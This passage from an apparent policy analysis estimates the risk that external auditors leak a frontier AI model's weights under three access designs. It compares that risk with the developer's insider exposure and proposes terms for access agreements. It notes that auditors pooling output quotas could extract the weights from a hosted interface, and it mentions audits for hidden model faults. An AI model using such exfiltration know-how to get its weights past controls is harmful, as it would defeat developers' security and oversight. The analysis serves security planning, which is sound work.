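| One organization | 0.07% (Microsoft's early-warning partners) | 0.7% (UK Biobank downloads, per project) | 5% (LLaMA, if Meta approved 1,000 people) |
| A shared failure in design C | 1% (guess) | 5% (guess) | 20% (one on UK Biobank's platform in about five years) |
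| A shared failure in design A or B | 0.1% (guess) | 0.5% (guess) | 2% (guess) |

Designs A and C are assumed to have the same leak rates for organizations, because UK Biobank's platform leaked at 0.06% per project per year, or 0.6% if only one leak in ten was discovered, and those figures are close to the low and middle rates in the table. Design B is assigned no organizational risk, because the auditors keep everything on the developer's machines. Shared failures are assumed to be a tenth as likely in A, where the server that delivers the copies is open for only about a month, and in B, where the system has no internet connection.

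The organizational rates already include some leaks by staff, so adding the risk from people counts those leaks twice. LLaMA's leak rate is also for individual applicants, and the estimate applies it to organizations only because nobody has published a better figure.

At the middle rates, design A's chance of no leak is 0.9998^200 × 0.993^20 × 0.995, or 83%.

| Design | Risk from people | Risk from organizations | Risk from shared failure | Any leak, middle rates | Any leak, low to high rates |
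|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copies | 3.9% | 13.1% | 0.5% | 17% | 1.6% to 71% |
| B: on the premises | 0.6% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% to 4.9% |
| C: remote interface | 2.0% | 13.1% | 5.0% | 19% | 2.4% to 74% |

The remote interface leaks slightly more often than the copies do, but its leaks are less likely to expose the weights. In design A, anyone who leaks can leak the weights, so the estimate pessimistically assumes that every leak includes them. In B and C, a thief also has to get a huge file past the limit on outgoing data. If one leak in 100 exposed the full weights, the yearly chance of losing them would be about 0.01% in B and 0.2% in C, compared with 17% in A. The one-in-100 figure is an assumption that doesn't come from any of the past cases. If it were one in ten, the chances would be 0.1% and 2%, still far below A's.

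### How does this compare with the developer's existing risk?

Some leaks would happen without any auditors. If the developer's staff and suppliers have a yearly chance b of leaking the same material, and the auditors have a chance a, the auditors add a × (1 − b) to the total chance of a leak. If b is 10%, design B raises that total from 10% to 11%.

No developer has published b or a count of the people who can reach its weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* lists ten security controls, including a requirement that a second employee approve each request for access to the weights, but its account of weight security does not include the number of people with access. Anthropic also offered its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so at least some of the exposure lies outside the company. Design A would add 20 organizations, probably with much weaker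 security than those three.

The only public estimates of how many insiders can get access to model weights come from an online argument about Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), which sets out its security commitments. The policy excludes attacks by insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* estimates that this group numbers 2,000 to 3,000 if it includes data-centre staff at the cloud companies. Habryka and others had assumed it meant 50 to 100 people. An Anthropic employee replied that most of the group worked at Anthropic, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to the weights. These are guesses, but they show that any comparison with auditors depends heavily on how access is defined.

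| Design | People added | Increase if 75 people already have access | Increase if 2,500 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 267% | 8% |
| B | 30 | 40% | 1.2% |
| C | 100 | 133% | 4% |

A recommended limit on how many people have access may be a better yardstick than the actual number, which is unknown. For a developer that wants to protect its weights from criminal groups and insiders, RAND (2024) suggests that at most 100 people, including the developer's own staff, should be able to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output. The limit is 50 for working with the weights on an isolated network and 20 for being able to copy them. Design B's auditors would take up 30 of the 100 places, and design C's users would take all of them. Design A would give copies to ten times as many people as the limit of 20. RAND also says that suppliers whose staff could access the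 weights should be as secure as the developer, a standard that few auditors could meet.

The developer's own risk may also be rising. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent as the company adds computing power from providers with uneven security. It also expects thieves to have more reason to steal weights as it blocks other ways of copying its models.

### Which change helps most?

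The next table starts from design A at the middle rates and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to design A | Any leak | Leak of the full weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 17% |
| Five staff per organization instead of ten | 15% | 15% |
| Five organizations instead of 20, with ten staff each | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Three months instead of a year, with every copy deleted | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Vetting that prevents 31% of leaks by people | 16% | 16% |
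| Vetting that prevents 83% of leaks by people | 14% | 14% |
| Hosted access for the same 200 people | 21% | 0.2% |

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers reduces the risk most, even though it slightly raises the chance of some kind of leak. The size of the benefit depends on the guess that one in 100 leaks from a hosted program exposes the weights. But hosting would still reduce the risk more than cutting the program to a quarter of its size, as long as fewer than about one in four of those leaks exposed the weights.

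Vetting reduces risk little in design A because organizations cause most of it. It helps more in design B, where vetting that prevented 83% of leaks by people would cut the total risk from 1.1% to 0.6%. The vetting figures are also hypothetical, because they come from the earlier examples, which assume that rejected applicants would have leaked ten or a hundred times as often as others.

Cutting the number of organizations helps much more than cutting the number of staff at each. In the table of rates, one organization is 35 times as likely to leak as one person, though the true ratio could be much smaller. A shorter program helps as much as a smaller one only if recipients delete their copies, and about 700 institutions had not confirmed to UK Biobank that they had done so.

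The number of users also affects how well hosting works. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, for example by limiting each of perhaps 50 researcher accounts to 1 gigabyte a month. But 50 people pooling their quotas could take out 600 gigabytes in a year, more than half of a 1-terabyte file. Design C's 100 users could take out the whole file in ten months. The developer therefore needs a limit for the whole program as well as one for each user.

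*Implications of the AI security gap* points out that limits on exporting data from a hosted model may be especially hard on work that studies the model's internals. RAND adds that much existing software for such work gives its users full access to the weights. A developer that chooses design B or C may therefore have to rebuild those tools before auditors can use the access it offers.

### How bad would each leak be?

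The next table sets the harm from a public leak of the weights at 100 units and multiplies the harm from each type of leak by the chance of that leak in a given year.

| Harm from a hosted leak that the developer cuts off | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 17 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 10 units | 17 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 100 units | 17 | 1.1 | 19 |

Design C is much safer than Design A unless a typical hosted leak does nearly as much harm as publishing the weights. A leak is more likely to do that much harm if the intruder is a spy than if it is a curious Discord group. Design B is the safest in every row because it involves few people, no copies and no remote logins.

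The harm from a public leak also depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. Suppose they take nine months to match the audited model, and the harm is proportional to the months that remain when it leaks. A leak on the first day would give everyone the model nine months early, and a leak in the tenth month would do no extra harm. If a leak is equally likely at any time, cutting the program from a year to its first three months would reduce expected harm by about 44%. This is less than the 75% cut in the program's length because leaks in the later months do the least harm. The first weeks of an audit, often before the model's release, need the strictest controls.

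Covert theft by a foreign state is harder to include, because the middle rates come mostly from leaks that became public. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never been made public. If, as a pure guess, a state has a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one auditor that holds them, its chance of stealing them from at least one of 20 auditors is about 33% a year.

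How much the copies add to the risk of state theft depends on how likely the state is to get the weights anyway. They would add only about 3 percentage points if the state already had a 90% chance of stealing the weights from the developer, but 30 points if it had a 10% chance. Since developers can't yet stop the most capable states, the copies might add little to this risk today, but they would undo much of the benefit if a developer improved its own security.

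### Can rates from other fields say anything about AI auditors?

The rates above may not apply to AI auditors, who differ from the accountants and medical researchers in the data. They differ even more from film voters and spies, but none of the rates comes from films, and the data on spies affect only the low estimate. A foreign government would pay far more for a frontier model's weights than for a list of audits due for inspection, which suggests that the true rates are higher. On the other hand, auditors whose careers depend on developers' trust may be more careful than most people.

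The size of the risk is therefore very uncertain, but the comparison between A and B is less so. If every middle rate were ten times lower, A would have a 1.8% chance of a leak and B 0.1%. If every rate were ten times higher, A would have an 85% chance and B 11%. At the middle rates, B would be as likely to leak as A only if each auditor on the premises were about 30 times as likely to leak as a PCAOB employee. Even then, B's leaks would usually not include the weights.

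The comparison between A and C is less reliable because it depends on how well an output limit works against people trying to defeat it, which nobody has measured.

### Is any added risk too much?

Developers already accept extra exposure of their models for reasons other than auditing. A company that hires 30 researchers and lets them work with the weights takes on about as much risk from people as design B, and Anthropic let about 50,000 contractors use its models to collect feedback. A developer might object that a model capable of helping with a biological weapon is too dangerous for any extra exposure, but refusing auditors on those grounds would be inconsistent unless it applied the same rule to hiring and outsourcing.

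An audit can also prevent harm. In AuditBench, white-box tools raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points on the models where they helped most. If one model in ten has a hidden fault of that kind, auditors would find one extra fault in about 150 audits by using the tools. The deeper access would be worthwhile if losing the weights was no more than about 30 times as bad as missing a fault, assuming that design B covered one such audit a year and that a hosted leak did a hundredth of the harm of losing the weights. More audits a year would strengthen the case.

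The objection is right where access adds risk and no benefit, as white-box tools would have on some AuditBench models. Auditors should therefore try the best black-box methods first. The objection is also right about design A in almost every case, because auditors rarely need a copy of the weights.

### Terms for an access agreement

Hurel and colleagues recommend that access agreements set end dates, require security breaches to be reported, and require an assessment of the auditor's security before work begins. The table builds on their list, and its time limits are suggestions.

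| Subject | What the developer and auditor should agree |
|---|---|
| Named people | Each login belongs to one named person and requires a hardware key. The auditor also lists colleagues and IT staff who could reach the material, and reports any change within a day. |
| The weights | They stay on the developer's servers. One output limit covers all auditors together, and someone checks what leaves. |
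| End date | Access expires automatically and needs a fresh decision to renew. Within a week, both sides confirm that they have closed accounts and deleted data. |
| Incidents | Each side reports a suspected leak to the other within 24 hours. Nobody loses access just for promptly reporting an honest mistake. |
| Work for rivals | Nobody studies the internals of two competing developers' models at once. People who learned how the developer trains its models wait six months before joining a competitor, on full pay. |
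| Safety concerns | Auditors can take a concern to the developer's board or a regulator without asking permission, and the developer can't retaliate by ending their access. |

Any limit on auditors working for rivals should depend on what they saw. Someone who only queried a model knows little that a competitor could use, so a promise of confidentiality may be enough. A six-month limit would cover much of the period before open-weight models catch up. However, California, where several leading developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. An alternative is a long notice period, during which the auditing organization closes the auditor's access but keeps paying them. Developers could pay for this through a shared fund, so that no evaluator depends on one company.

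Hurel and colleagues suggest legal protection for good-faith research and a deadline for telling the developer about dangerous abilities. They don't include a protected route for an auditor who thinks the developer is ignoring a danger. Without one, the auditor may go to a journalist, as Antoine Deltour did with PwC's tax rulings. The agreement should let auditors show a regulator any evidence it needs except the weights, and let the regulator decide whether to publish details that could help an attacker.

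If developers published yearly totals from the incident reports, along with the number of auditors and days of access, researchers could replace the borrowed rates above with measured ones. Developers would need to pool their records, because a single developer with 30 auditors a year and a true leak rate of 0.02% per auditor would wait more than 150 years on average for its first leak.
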